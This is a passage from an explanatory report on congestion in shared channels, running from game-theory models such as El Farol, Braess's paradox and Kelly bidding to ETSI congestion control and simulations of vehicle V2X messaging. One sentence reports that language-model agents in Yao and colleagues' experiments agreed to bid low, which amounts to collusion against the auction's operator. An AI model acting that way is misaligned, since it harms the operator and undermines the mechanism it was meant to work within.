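Rosenthal's argument assumes that agents move one at a time. Suppose the fixed delay on channel B is 4 instead of 6, and all six agents are on A. Each sees that B would be faster, so if they decide simultaneously, all six move. Now A is empty and looks even better, so they all move back.

The economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem in 1994, named after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people want to go to the bar, but only if no more than sixty turn up, and they must all decide at once from past attendance. If everyone uses the same forecasting method, the forecast will be wrong, because all hundred go when it predicts a quiet night and nobody goes when it predicts a crowd. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side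 win.

In both games, agents do better as a group if they reason differently from each other. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, trace this finding through the earlier literature. The language models they tested overloaded the resource more often than a simple benchmark in which each agent independently goes with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. For the bar, the benchmark gives a probability of 0.6 and an average attendance of 60, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If the decisions of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.1, and the standard deviation rises to 16.

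If people randomize independently, the bar is still overcrowded on almost half of all nights, because average attendance equals the limit. If each person goes with probability 0.5 instead, the bar is overcrowded on only about 2% of nights, but an average of ten of the sixty places stay empty. The same trade-off applies to software agents that all read the same load report and decide whether to call a server.

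### When better information makes users worse off

The forecasts in the bar problem turn out wrong, but accurate information can also do harm, through a mechanism that the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in road networks. Roughgarden and Tardos give a simple version. Traffic can take either of two routes, each with one link whose delay is fixed at 1 and one whose delay equals the share of traffic using it. Half the traffic takes each route, so everyone's delay is 1.5. A new shortcut with no delay then lets agents use both variable links and avoid both fixed ones. A variable link never takes longer than a fixed one, so every agent switches, and everyone's delay rises to 2. No agent can do better by switching back alone, because the old routes now take 2 as well.

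The effect is the same if the shortcut has always existed and a navigation service tells everyone about it. Every agent knows more and uses the knowledge sensibly, but arrives later. With linear delays and many small agents, the 4/3 limit means that such news can raise the total delay by at most a third, which is the increase in this example.

Hsu and Su (2010), in *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture*, found a similar paradox in a model of a radio channel where selfish senders try to reach a required throughput with as little transmission power as possible. Telling the senders how good their channels currently are can make the system perform worse. For identical senders, they proved that this happens when the receiver picks out the strongest signal by power alone, and under some conditions when noise and interference also count. The proof does not establish how often real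 radios would meet those conditions.

### Remedies

A toll can charge each agent for the delay it causes others. In the six-agent example, each of the n users of channel A adds one unit of delay to the n − 1 others, so the toll should be worth n − 1 units. Delay plus toll on A is then 2n − 1. With three users this is 5 each, less than the 6 on channel B, but a fourth user would raise it to 7. Three agents on each channel is now the only equilibrium, and the total delay is 27. For many small agents and a delay ℓ(x), the corresponding toll is xℓ′(x), where ℓ′ is the rate at which delay rises with load. This follows from a result, restated by Roughgarden and Tardos, that under suitable conditions the arrangement with the least total delay is an equilibrium once agents count this extra term as part of their delay.

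A fee can also improve random access. With ten agents and c = 0.1, a fee of 0.29 per attempt lowers p to 0.1 and raises the share of successful slots to 39%. The agents still gain nothing after paying, but the fees total 0.29 per slot, which an operator could return to them in equal shares.

Tolls and fees favour agents with rich owners, though, and an ambulance should not have to outbid a delivery van. Someone also has to measure the harm and collect the money. One alternative is to build the price into the agent's software, so that no money changes hands. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies this approach, in which a designer gives each agent an objective chosen so that the resulting equilibria are good for the group. It works less well when agents cannot observe each other. In one four-agent example with a blind agent and an isolated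 one, even the best choice of objectives guarantees only half of the achievable value. The approach also depends on owners not modifying the software, and MacKenzie and Wicker warn that owners have an incentive to do so. Another alternative, which also requires no payments, is to slow some links deliberately. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that this can reduce the worst ratio for two parallel links from 4/3 to about 1.19.

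The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a mechanism in which the operator does not need to know what capacity is worth to anyone. Each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all bids. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the theory. If agents treat the price per unit as given, the allocation maximizes total value. But a large bidder knows that its own bid raises the price, so it bids less. Suppose one agent values the whole capacity at 2 and another values it at 1. Giving everything to the first agent yields the highest total value, 2. At equilibrium they bid 4/9 and 2/9, so the second agent gets a third of the capacity and the total value is 5/3.

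That 17% loss is within a general limit, as strategic bidding never lowers total value by more than a quarter of its maximum. Bidders may also agree to bid low, as language models did in one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, but if they all cut their bids by the same factor, the shares stay the same and only the operator loses. A more basic problem is that someone has to collect the bids and divide the capacity. A computing service or a cellular base station can do this, but cars broadcasting directly to each other have no such operator.

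Scheduling assigns each agent a channel or a turn without using prices, but the best assignment may be very hard to compute. Meyers and Schulz (2008) showed that finding the best arrangement for the agents as a group in a congestion game is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. Some versions are hard even to approximate. Others are easy, and identical agents sharing one channel can take turns. They may not need a central scheduler, since the senders in Topbas and colleagues' scheme reach a collision-free schedule using one bit of feedback per slot.

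The risk of collision also gives selfish agents a reason to keep to a schedule. An agent that sends during another's turn causes a collision, so it spends resources on the attempt and gets nothing through. Capture weakens this deterrent, because a sender close to the receiver could drown out the agent whose turn it is.

If agents share a channel repeatedly, they can punish overuse. Suppose ten agents with c = 0.1 agree to send with probability 0.1, so that each gains 0.029 per slot. If one starts sending in every slot, it gains 0.29 per slot and the others get nothing through. Once the others notice, they raise their own probabilities to 0.23, after which the cheater gains nothing on average. Cheating for k slots before the others respond earns as much as 10k slots of honest use, so the threat of punishment deters only agents that expect to share the channel for more than 10k slots. Two cars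 driving towards each other at 30 metres per second each, with a radio range of 300 metres, are in contact for ten seconds, so they would have to detect cheating within one second for the threat to work.

Cheating is difficult to detect because a message lost to it looks much the same as one lost because of a lorry or chance, and mistaken punishment would cause more collisions. Theory offers some encouragement. *Spectrum Sharing For Information Freshness* (2023) treats the competition for fresh information as a repeated game. *Stability of Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users under Delay Constraint* shows that repeated play can sustain any pattern of sending probabilities as an equilibrium without reducing the best throughput, even when users are impatient, but this leaves open which pattern the agents would settle on. For cars that meet only briefly, a regulator could instead penalize the manufacturer,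 which sells radios for years and has much more to lose than any one car gains by cheating for ten seconds.

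## Simulations of vehicles broadcasting their own position

Cars limit radio congestion through built-in rules, not incentives. Manufacturers program each car's radio to measure how busy the channel is and send less when it is crowded. Testing such rules on a real road would take hundreds or thousands of equipped cars, so researchers mostly use simulations.

A typical simulation combines a traffic model, often the open-source program SUMO, with models of radio propagation and the protocol stack, the layers of software in each radio. The traffic model moves the cars. The propagation model calculates the strength of each transmission at every other car. The protocol stack determines when a car generates a message, whether congestion control allows it to be sent, and whether a receiver can decode it.

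In *Stability Challenges and Enhancements for Vehicular Channel Congestion Control Approaches*, Rostami, Cheng and colleagues simulated 500, 1,000 or 1,500 cars on a 4-kilometre highway with a winding stretch in the middle, where constant turning triggers extra messages. They measured the share of messages lost, the gaps between messages received from the same car, and the tracking error, which is the distance between a car's true position and the position a receiver extrapolates from its last message. Because the traffic simulator SUMO had computed all the movements in advance, a lost message could not make a car brake late, and tracking error is the closest measure the simulation has of a wrong decision.

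*NS3Learn* (2026) lists four causes of message loss, of which only collisions become more common just because more cars are present. If a simulation reports only total losses, readers can therefore mistake losses caused by distance for losses caused by congestion.

### Reactive congestion control

European rules require decentralised congestion control (DCC), in which each vehicle limits its own sending based on the load it measures. ETSI's *Decentralized Congestion Control Mechanisms for Intelligent Transport Systems* (2018) lets manufacturers of Wi-Fi-based radios choose between a reactive and an adaptive algorithm. The reactive algorithm looks up the busy ratio in a table. The first two columns below give ETSI's suggested settings for messages of up to 0.5 milliseconds, and the third shows the load that 400 cars would create if they all sent 0.5-millisecond messages at the listed rate.

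| Measured busy ratio | Messages allowed per second | Load from 400 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 20 | 400% |
| 30 to 39% | 10 | 200% |
| 40 to 49% | 5 | 100% |
| 50 to 65% | 4 | 80% |
| Above 65% | 1 | 20% |

With 400 cars, no row of the table sets a message rate that produces a load within that row's range. At four messages a second the channel is too busy, so the cars drop to one. The channel then looks nearly empty, so they return to four. With 300 cars, four messages a second would create a load of 60%, and the system could settle there. Whether the table works therefore depends on how many cars are present.

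*On the Connectivity Problem of ETSI DCC Algorithm* (2017) simulated this kind of oscillation under an older version of the standard, which cut transmission power as well as the sending rate. Cars in a traffic jam went into the most restrictive state, detected a quiet channel for five seconds, and then raised their rate and power together, which overloaded the channel again. Cars moving freely at 72 km/h on the other carriageway sensed the jam's transmissions and cut their power so far that their messages failed to reach a car 40 metres away. ETSI's 2018 suggested settings change only the sending rate.

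Rostami and colleagues found that the load can oscillate even when the sending rate stays constant. With 1,000 cars and an earlier version of the table, each car kept sending every half second, but the busy ratio swung between 2% and 70% because the cars were transmitting in clusters. They all measured the load at the same moments. When it fell, their sending interval shortened, and many cars for which the new interval had already expired sent immediately. These cars then shared the same interval, so their transmissions stayed synchronized.

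Starting each car's measurements at a random time and replacing the table's steps with a continuous function broke up the clusters and reduced losses, gaps and tracking errors. But random timing may be hard to keep, because a proposed extension that lets cars share their load measurements relies on all cars measuring at the same time.

### Adaptive congestion control

The adaptive algorithm derives from one that Bansal, Kenney and Rohrs (2013) introduced in *LIMERIC*. Each car has an allowance δ, the largest share of time for which it may transmit. In ETSI's version, the car updates it every 200 milliseconds:

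δ(t) = (1 − α)δ(t − 1) + β(T − CBR),

where T is the target busy ratio and CBR is the measured one, averaged over recent readings. The allowance tends to grow when the channel is quieter than the target and to shrink when it is busier. The factor 1 − α makes every car give up a small fraction of its allowance at each step. Cars with large allowances lose more, so the allowances gradually become equal.

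Suppose N cars can all hear each other, use their full allowances and never overlap. The busy ratio is then Nδ. In the steady state the allowance no longer changes, so

δ = (1 − α)δ + β(T − Nδ),

which rearranges to

δ = βT/(α + βN).

ETSI sets α = 0.016, β = 0.0012 and T = 0.68. For 100 cars, δ is 0.000816/0.136, or 0.006, so each car may transmit for 6 milliseconds per second, enough for twelve 0.5-millisecond messages. For 400 cars, δ is about 0.00165, which allows each car 3.3 messages a second. Without control, 400 cars each sending ten messages a second would need twice the available airtime.

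| Cars in range | Messages allowed per second | Busy ratio if all are sent | Average age without losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 s |
| 200 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.08 s |
| 400 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.15 s |
| 800 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.30 s |

The ages are half the gap between messages and ignore the short transmission delay. The first row uses a gap of 0.1 seconds because the awareness rules cap each car at ten messages a second anyway. DCC starts to lower that cap when about 120 cars are in range. A car moving steadily at 50 km/h sends only three or four messages a second, so DCC makes no difference to it until nearly 400 cars are in range.

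Longer gaps between messages matter more for fast cars because they travel further in each gap. With 400 cars in range, a car travelling at 130 km/h moves 11 metres between messages instead of about 4, and other cars can learn of sudden braking up to 0.3 seconds late. If half the messages also fail at random, the average age of the information triples, from 0.15 to 0.46 seconds.

In Rostami and colleagues' simulations, LIMERIC kept the busy ratio steady and lost about the same share of messages at all three traffic densities. Between distant cars, congestion control cut the 95th-percentile time between received messages by a factor of two to eight compared with uncontrolled sending at ten messages a second. Between nearby cars, uncontrolled sending sometimes made this time shorter, because a strong signal often survives a collision.

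The steady state takes time to reach, however. Soto, Amador and colleagues (2019), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of the ETSI Adaptive DCC Algorithm*, considered 25 cars meeting a group of 100 at a junction. The small group had already settled on an allowance of 0.0177 and the large one on 0.006. The correction for load is the same for every car, so only α reduces the difference between them. With α at 0.016, the difference takes 8.6 seconds to halve. Ten seconds after the groups met, cars from the larger group could still send only 42% as often as the others. Raising α to 0.1 whenever an allowance needed to fall increased this to 91%.

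The algorithm also has difficulty when a traffic jam starts moving. Stationary cars send little, so they measure a quiet channel and their allowances rise to the maximum, which lets each car transmit 3% of the time. If 100 cars then send as much as they are allowed, Soto and colleagues calculate that the load takes 9.4 seconds to fall below the target, or 2.4 seconds with their change. This applies to cars that also run other services, because awareness messages alone could not use such large allowances. The algorithm sets a minimum allowance of 0.06% of the time so that every car can always send something. With more than about 1,130 cars, the minimum allowances alone add up to more than the target.

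### How cellular radios reserve capacity

Cellular V2X adds a different problem. A car choosing its own capacity has to predict which slots and subchannels other cars will use. Toghi, Saifuddin and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Distributed Congestion Control in Cellular Vehicle-to-everything Networks*, describe the 4G procedure:

1. The car keeps a record of what it has received over the last second.
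2. When it needs a slot, it lists the upcoming ones and removes those that correspond to strong messages it has decoded. If too few remain, it raises the power threshold and tries again.
3. It ranks the remaining slots by average received power and chooses from the quietest, which make up 20% of the original list.
4. It reuses its choice periodically for a random number of messages, between 5 and 15 in their simulation. It then switches with a set probability, here 20%, and otherwise keeps the slot for another round.

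On average, a car therefore keeps a slot for about 50 messages, or five seconds at ten messages a second. Keeping a slot this long helps other cars predict which slots will be free. According to *5G NR-V2X Scheduling Approaches for CPM Variable Size Traffic* (2026), it also reduces the risk of message collisions, because fewer cars choose slots at the same time.

Two cars can still choose the same slot if they select before hearing each other's reservation, or if a building blocks the signal between them. Their messages then collide repeatedly, and neither car can detect this directly, because it hears nothing while transmitting and gets no acknowledgements. With the settings above, it takes roughly 25 messages, or two and a half seconds, before one of them switches. In that time, a car could go undetected for its whole approach to a junction.

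Toghi and colleagues simulated 300 to 4,800 cars on a 3.6-kilometre, twelve-lane highway, using a propagation model based on field measurements. The channel could carry 200 messages every 0.1 seconds, so if each car sent ten messages a second, even perfect scheduling could serve at most 200 cars within range of each other. Without congestion control, the delivery ratio in dense traffic fell below 10% at fairly short distances. They then added an American congestion-control rule designed for Wi-Fi-based radios. Under this rule, a car with up to 25 others within 100 metres sends every 0.1 seconds, a car with 50 sends every 0.2 seconds, and the interval can rise to 0.6 seconds. Cars also reduce their transmission power as the channel fills, but a car sends an extra message whenever other cars' estimates of its position are likely to be off by more than 50 centimetres. The rule greatly improved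 delivery, and the average amount of data received from each neighbour did not fall, even though each car sent less.

Several changes could make repeated collisions rarer. The 5G version lets a car choose a new slot for every message, which stops collisions from repeating but makes the car's next transmission harder to predict. The car can also send several copies of each message, but these add to the load. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* proposes receivers that decode one copy and then subtract the others from the signals they interfered with, which may make more messages readable.

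*Repeated Contention Scheduling* (Rolich, Tricco and colleagues, 2026) drops long reservations. Cars competing for a subchannel each transmit a randomly chosen tone while listening for lower ones. A car that hears a lower tone withdraws, and the rest repeat the contest. With n cars, m tones and r rounds, the chance of a collision is at most n/(2m^r). For 20 cars, ten tones and three rounds, this limit is 1%. In the simulations, this method delivered more messages and fresher information than either standard method, especially under heavy load. However, the simulations assumed that all cars could hear each other, which excluded hidden senders, a major cause of repeated collisions.

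### Recorded traffic

In most of these simulations, the researchers chose how many cars to put on the road, often enough to overload the channel. Arockiasamy and Vinel instead used drone recordings of German traffic, which covered 110,516 vehicles at six highway sites near Cologne and 8,233 at four urban intersections. They reconstructed the routes in SUMO and assumed that every moving vehicle had a Wi-Fi-based radio sending awareness messages under reactive DCC. The radios were simulated, so all the communication results come from simulation.

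| | Highways | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between messages sent | 0.17 to 0.19 s | 0.29 to 0.41 s |
| Highest busy ratio in the busiest recording | about 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Vehicles at that peak | about 78 | 16 |
| Packet delivery ratio | close to 100% | 94 to 100% |

The average busy ratio stayed well below 0.1 at every site, and the peaks were brief. DCC held back no messages on the highways and almost none at the intersections, although receivers at the intersections discarded about 3% of messages during short bursts. Arockiasamy and Vinel conclude that synthetic traffic may overstate congestion and that real cars may need congestion control less often than simulations suggest.

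The recordings support this only in part, because each highway recording covers about 420 metres of road. The simulation omits cars beyond that stretch, but a real radio would also pick up many of their transmissions. If equally dense traffic extended 500 metres in each direction and every car counted fully, the peak busy ratio would rise from 0.08 to about 0.19. At one kilometre in each direction, it would be about 0.38, enough to trigger the first restriction in ETSI's table. Distant signals are weaker, so the true ratio would probably be lower, but the margin below that restriction is still smaller than the simulated 0.08 suggests.

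The high delivery ratio is also a poor measure of reception between distant cars. Beyond 200 metres on the highways, the average gap between received messages was 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, so cars at that distance received roughly one message in five. Because the channel carried so little load, the likely cause is weak signals, which congestion control cannot fix.

SUMO also did not replay the recorded movements exactly. It took speeds and accelerations from the recordings but applied its own traffic rules, and at one intersection the average journey took 4.2 seconds longer than in reality. This probably matters less than the missing road. The study is still good evidence that awareness messages alone seldom fill a channel in ordinary traffic, but it does not show what happens when a long jam starts moving or when cars send other messages too.

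### Several services in the 5.9 GHz band

*LTE-V2X Scalability and Spectrum Requirements to Support Multiple V2X Services* (Sepulcre, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the total bandwidth cars need to send awareness messages, lists of detected objects (CPMs) and messages about planned manoeuvres. Its model adds up the radio resources used by every car that a given car can detect, then divides the total by the highest acceptable load on one 10 MHz channel.

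For a six-lane highway with 100 vehicles per kilometre, which is light traffic, the answer was 5.5 to 7.8 channels if 90% of messages were to arrive at 300 metres. A faster transmission mode with less error protection reduced this to between 3.4 and 5.0. The requirement itself makes a large difference:

| Share of messages that must arrive | Distance | 10 MHz channels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 m | about 3, with the best transmission mode |
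| 99% | 300 m | 5 to 6, with a well-chosen mode |
| 99.9% | 400 m | at least 10 |

This is consistent with the low loads in the recorded traffic, because the recordings show what early services would need on a short piece of road, while the bandwidth model concerns services that few cars yet use. In the model's best case, a car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 4.5 milliseconds of channel time per second for its awareness messages, but nearly 18 for all three services. The model also counts cars far beyond a 420-metre stretch and adds repeat transmissions when needed to meet the reliability target.

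Since the United States cut the spectrum for vehicle communication to 30 MHz in 2020, it has had room for only three 10 MHz channels. If cars there needed 5.5 to 7.8 channels and congestion control discarded the excess evenly, they could send only 39 to 54% of their messages. With the faster mode, they could send 60 to 88%. ITS America, an industry group that Sepulcre and colleagues cite, also concluded that perception and manoeuvre messages would need more than 30 MHz.

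In Europe, the equipment standard that ETSI cites covers 5,855 to 5,925 MHz, but not all of this 70 MHz is reserved for safety messages. It amounts to seven channels, which would meet the lower estimate of 5.5 but not the upper one of 7.8. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group, estimated that its planned services would need at least 70 MHz, while the rival cellular association 5GAA estimated a need for 50 to 60 MHz.

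Under the adaptive formula, cars send messages less often when they have less spectrum, so the age of information rises. If 400 cars spread their awareness messages evenly over two channels and every car listened to both, each could send 6.4 messages a second, and the average age would be 0.08 seconds. On a single channel, each could send 3.3 messages a second, and the average age would be 0.15 seconds.

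Dividing the band between the two incompatible families of radio also leaves some cars unable to communicate with each other. If half the cars use each family, a car receives nothing from half its neighbours, however much capacity is free. Fitting every car with both radios would let each receive either kind of message. Until then, a car with both would have to send every message twice to reach all the neighbours that have only one.

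### Sharing by need

When capacity is short, equal shares may not be the best way to divide it. ETSI's adaptive algorithm gives every car the same allowance, even though a car with good sensors has more to report. In *Demand- and Priority-Aware Adaptive Congestion Control for Heterogeneous V2X Service Requirements*, Sepulcre, Tortosa-Garcia and Gozalvez (2026) make the algorithm's parameter β proportional to the data rate a car needs. In the steady state, each car's share is proportional to its β, so a car that needs three times the data rate gets three times the allowance.

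One simulation had 60 stationary cars, some running one service and others two or three. The cars' needs ranged from 17 to about 345 kilobits per second. Under ETSI's algorithm, cars with one service got everything they asked for, while the others had to cut back sharply. Under the new rule, all services lost about the same proportion. In a highway simulation with awareness messages and CPMs, ETSI's algorithm penalized the cars with better sensors, while the new rule treated both groups about equally.

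Cars also need to coordinate priorities, because one car might cut its urgent messages while its neighbours are still sending unimportant ones. Under the new rule, a car that hears lower-priority messages from others may send its highest-priority service at the full rate. In the 60-car test, the highest-priority service kept its full rate and the lowest-priority one stopped entirely. ETSI's algorithm had a similar result in that test, but only because the highest-priority service also needed the least capacity.

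The scheme has drawbacks that these tests do not measure. Each car calculates its own β, so a manufacturer that overstated its cars' needs would gain capacity for them and leave less for other cars. Larger values of β can also make the load unstable. According to Soto and colleagues, the basic algorithm settles if α + βN is less than 2. With ETSI's β this holds for up to about 1,650 cars, but if β were twenty times as large for every car, the limit would be about 80. Caps on how far an allowance can change in one step would limit the swings but not necessarily stop them.

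Cars can also save capacity by leaving out information that others already have, but they may misjudge what others know. *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* simulated this in a city grid of 2 by 2 kilometres, where each car sent a list of detected objects every tenth of a second. Congestion control began to drop messages once there were more than about 200 cars, or only 50 per square kilometre. This again suggests that object lists fill a channel with far fewer cars than position messages do.

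The study compared two ways for a car to estimate what information other cars already have. A confident car assumes that all the others received whatever it received, while a cautious car estimates the chance that each neighbour did. Confident cars omitted relevant information from up to 15% of their messages, compared with fewer than 5% for cautious cars, but in heavy traffic receivers ended up with more relevant information when cars were confident. Cautious cars repeated far more information, about 80% of which was already known, and the extra load caused up to twice as many dropped messages. Neighbours also made up for more than half of the omissions by reporting the missing object themselves.

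These repairs still worked well when cars misjudged an object's relevance 40% of the time, as long as more than about 300 cars were present. They did not work well when the error rate was 80%. In the model, misjudgements happen by chance, but real cars running the same software could all misjudge the same cyclist in the same way, leaving fewer neighbours to report her.

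## Simulations of vehicles sharing what their sensors see

A collective perception message (CPM) lists the objects the sender has detected and gives the time and the sender's position and movement. Once a second, it also describes the sender's sensors. Each object's entry gives its type and position and, optionally, details such as its speed and the sender's confidence in the detection. Todisco and colleagues count 13 bytes for a basic entry. The rest of the message, including headers and security data, usually takes 137 bytes, but once a second it takes 289 because the sender attaches its full security certificate. A message therefore usually takes 150 bytes if it reports one object and 527 if it reports thirty.

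Optional fields can make the entries much larger. In their 2025 survey, Lyu and colleagues cite an estimate by Xhoxhi and Schiegg that CPMs on a highway need 11.8 MHz of spectrum with basic fields and 53.5 MHz with every field filled in. Awareness messages need about 4 MHz. The survey also cites Andreani and colleagues, who used recorded sensor data and found that realistic sensors detect fewer objects than the perfect sensors assumed in most simulations, so real messages may be smaller.

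A car checks up to ten times a second whether it has anything to report. Under the European rules of 2023, it reports a pedestrian when it first detects her and again whenever half a second has passed since its last report. It reports another vehicle again after one second, or sooner if that vehicle has moved, turned or changed speed enough to trigger its own awareness message. Each car considers only its own last report, so ten cars that see the same pedestrian will send ten reports of her every half second. Miyata and Shigeno (2025), in *Collective Perception Service with Risk and Redundancy-Based Object Selection in Cellular-V2X*, point out that the rules favour fast-moving objects, which several cars may report at once.

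The rules also produce many small messages, because objects come into view and become due for reporting at different times. Thandavarayan, Sepulcre and Gozalvez (2019), in *Generation of Cooperative Perception Messages for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a six-lane highway with 60 or 120 vehicles per kilometre. At both densities, each car sent nearly ten CPMs a second, and 50 to 60% of these listed four objects or fewer, even though each message carried about 200 bytes of headers.

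They proposed a remedy called look-ahead. When a car has to send a CPM anyway, it adds the objects it expects to be due for reporting within the next tenth of a second. At the higher density, each car then sent 5.4 messages a second instead of 9.6, with an average of 10.7 objects in each instead of 5.1. The cars reported more objects per second but used less of the channel, because they sent fewer headers.

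### When more sharing makes the view worse

Sharing detections can make driving considerably safer. *Collective Perception* (Schiegg, Llatser and colleagues, 2021) used more than 100 hours of recorded driving on German highways to estimate the effect on cars with a single set of all-round sensors. When at least 25% of vehicles shared detections, the estimated risk for these cars fell from serious accidents to collisions that would not cause even minor injuries.

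But every message takes airtime. Garlichs, Günther and Wolf (2019), in *Generation Rules for the Collective Perception Service*, simulated cars that listed 27 to 30 objects in messages of about 900 bytes. At 6 megabits per second, each message occupies the channel for 1.2 milliseconds. If each car sends ten a second, 83 cars would fill the channel. With 285-byte awareness messages sent at the same rate, it would take about 260 cars.

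Wolff, Xhoxhi and Tautz (2024), in *An Application Layer Multi-Hop Collective Perception Service for Vehicular Adhoc Networks*, found that more sharing became harmful beyond a certain point. They simulated a one-square-kilometre street grid and measured awareness, the share of objects within 200 metres that a car knew about. They compared ordinary collective perception messages (CPMs) with two forms of forwarding, which might help while few cars have the equipment. Radios repeat whole messages in the first form, while in the second each car merges objects it has heard about into its own next CPM.

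With 30 vehicles per kilometre and only 5% of them equipped, both forms of forwarding raised median awareness from 92% to 100%. Repeating whole messages raised the lower quartile from 56% to 98%, while forwarding merged lists raised it to 89%. With 60 vehicles per kilometre, merged lists gave better awareness as more cars were equipped. At 25% equipped, or about 15 equipped cars per kilometre, repeated messages saturated the channel. Congestion control then held messages back, and awareness fell below that of cars using merged lists.

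| Method, 25% of cars equipped | Median age of received information | Distance covered in that time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| No forwarding | 55 ms | 0.8 m |
| Merged lists | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Repeated messages | 285 ms | 4.0 m |

The ages combine both traffic densities, so they probably understate the delay in the denser traffic. Wolff and colleagues tested only two densities, and the turning point for this grid could lie anywhere between them.

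Ordinary CPMs can overload a channel even without forwarding. The survey describes simulations by Chtourou and colleagues in which every car sent CPMs. The busy ratio reached about 80%, and only about half the messages arrived. When cars left out objects in response to the load, the busy ratio fell to about 60% and three quarters of the messages arrived. The cars still had information about roughly as many objects, so the extra reports had added little awareness. With fewer equipped cars, leaving out objects made hardly any difference.

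The best amount of sharing also depends on how far away the receiver is. Todisco and colleagues simulated a highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre and a 20 MHz channel of 5G direct radio reserved for CPMs. When cars sent every detected object ten times a second, the nearest receivers got the most information, but delivery fell faster with distance than under any other setting. When cars sent five times a second or less, messages reached further, but nearby cars received fewer updates. Drivers sharing the same channel may therefore need different settings, for example if one is about to brake for the car in front and another is approaching a hidden junction.

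### The loss to awareness messages

CPMs can also displace awareness messages if the two share a channel. Garlichs and colleagues tested this in a deliberately extreme setting: 1,800 cars within a kilometre of the centre of twenty circular roads, all driving at 151 km/h. Every car tried to send ten awareness messages and ten CPMs a second. The table gives the median number of objects a car knew about from each kind of message.

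| Arrangement | Known from awareness messages | Known from CPMs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | about 480 | about 1,015 |
| Same channel, equal priority | almost 50% fewer | less than 10% fewer |
| Same channel, lower priority for CPMs | about 480 | about 100 |

Congestion control limited the total number of messages each car could send. When collective perception messages (CPMs) and awareness messages had equal priority, a new CPM replaced an awareness message waiting in the car's queue, so many awareness messages were never sent. Other software might discard the CPM instead, but Garlichs and colleagues expect both services to suffer either way. Giving CPMs lower priority protected the awareness messages but cut the information cars got from CPMs by about 90%.

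Ordinary traffic was much easier to handle than the extreme test. In simulated Luxembourg traffic, the median size of collective perception messages (CPMs) ranged from 50 to 110 bytes, and cars learned about nearly the same number of objects from CPMs whether or not the CPMs shared a channel with awareness messages. But the extreme test shows that a new service can harm an older one through the queue inside each car, before any signals collide.

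### Rules against repetition

ETSI has proposed several rules that let a car leave an object out of its messages based on what others have sent. *Analysis and Evaluation of Information Redundancy Mitigation for V2X Collective Perception* (Delooz, Willecke and colleagues, 2022) describes these rules and their drawbacks.

| Rule | A car leaves out an object if | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Others have reported it a set number of times in the last second | A few inaccurate reports can block a better one |
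| Movement | It has barely moved or changed speed since another car's last report | Some cars may have missed that report |
| Confidence | Another car recently reported it with higher confidence | Different sensors may calculate confidence differently |
| Distance | Another car within a set radius recently reported it | The car that reports it may have a worse view |

Another rule leaves out vehicles that already broadcast their own position, and another estimates how much each neighbour would learn from a report.

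Delooz and colleagues simulated rush hour in the German city of Ingolstadt. According to the survey, the movement rule cut the channel load by 75 to 80%, and the distance rule cut it by up to 90% with a radius of 200 metres, with little loss of awareness. The simulated sensors were perfect, so the study could not test the confidence rule. Perfect sensors also make it easy for a car to match a reported pedestrian to the one it sees. With real position errors, a car may count one pedestrian as two and send a redundant report, or mistake two pedestrians for one and leave one of them out of its messages.

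The movement rule can also keep cars from learning about distant objects. *Scalable Cooperative Perception for Connected and Automated Driving* (Thandavarayan, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier highway simulations. In light traffic, letting cars omit objects that had moved no more than 4 metres since another car's report cut the channel load by 58%, but it also reduced the distance at which cars had a 95% chance of learning about an object from 338 to 244 metres. A 1-metre limit cut the load by 17% and reduced the distance only to 322 metres.

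The rule also left many messages with only one object and a full set of headers. To avoid this, Thandavarayan and colleagues use the movement rule only to decide whether to send a message. If every object due for reporting is redundant, the car sends nothing. If at least one is new, the car sends it together with the redundant ones and those due next. The survey reports that this halved the busy ratio and improved object perception by 10 to 42%. But in two other studies that the survey describes, combining two of ETSI's rules saved less capacity and gave cars a worse view than using a single rule.

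Suppressing a cyclist's entire message is riskier, because there may be no other report of that cyclist. *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (2025) tests this for the awareness messages that cyclists' devices send about them. Under the European rule, a device can skip its message if another cyclist within 4 metres has reported nearly the same speed and direction. The study simulated the morning rush in Hannover, with only bicycles adding to the channel load.

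| | No suppression | European rule | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median busy ratio | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Highest busy ratio | 19.2% | 18% | 13.9% |
| Median share of road users perceived within 50 m | 80% | 66.6% | 71.4% |

The European rule allows a device to compare its cyclist's position with the one in another cyclist's old message. By then the two cyclists could be up to 9.9 metres apart. The adapted rule makes the comparison when the message arrives, so the devices it stops from sending messages mostly belong to cyclists who are standing still.

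Even without suppression, the highest load was below the 30% at which ETSI's reactive congestion control starts to tighten its limits. So in this simulation, suppression made cyclists harder to notice without relieving a shortage. It might be worthwhile where cars also use the channel, especially during short peaks, such as when a crowd of cyclists sets off at a green light, because congestion control may react too slowly to them.

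### Choosing objects by value

An early 2026 draft revision of the European CPM standard gives a larger role to the value of information (VoI), a score for how much a piece of data would help its receivers. Todisco and colleagues explain that cars would prioritize objects with higher scores, and that the number of objects they list would depend on the available capacity. A pedestrian stepping into the road would score much higher than a parked car. There is no agreed formula for the score.

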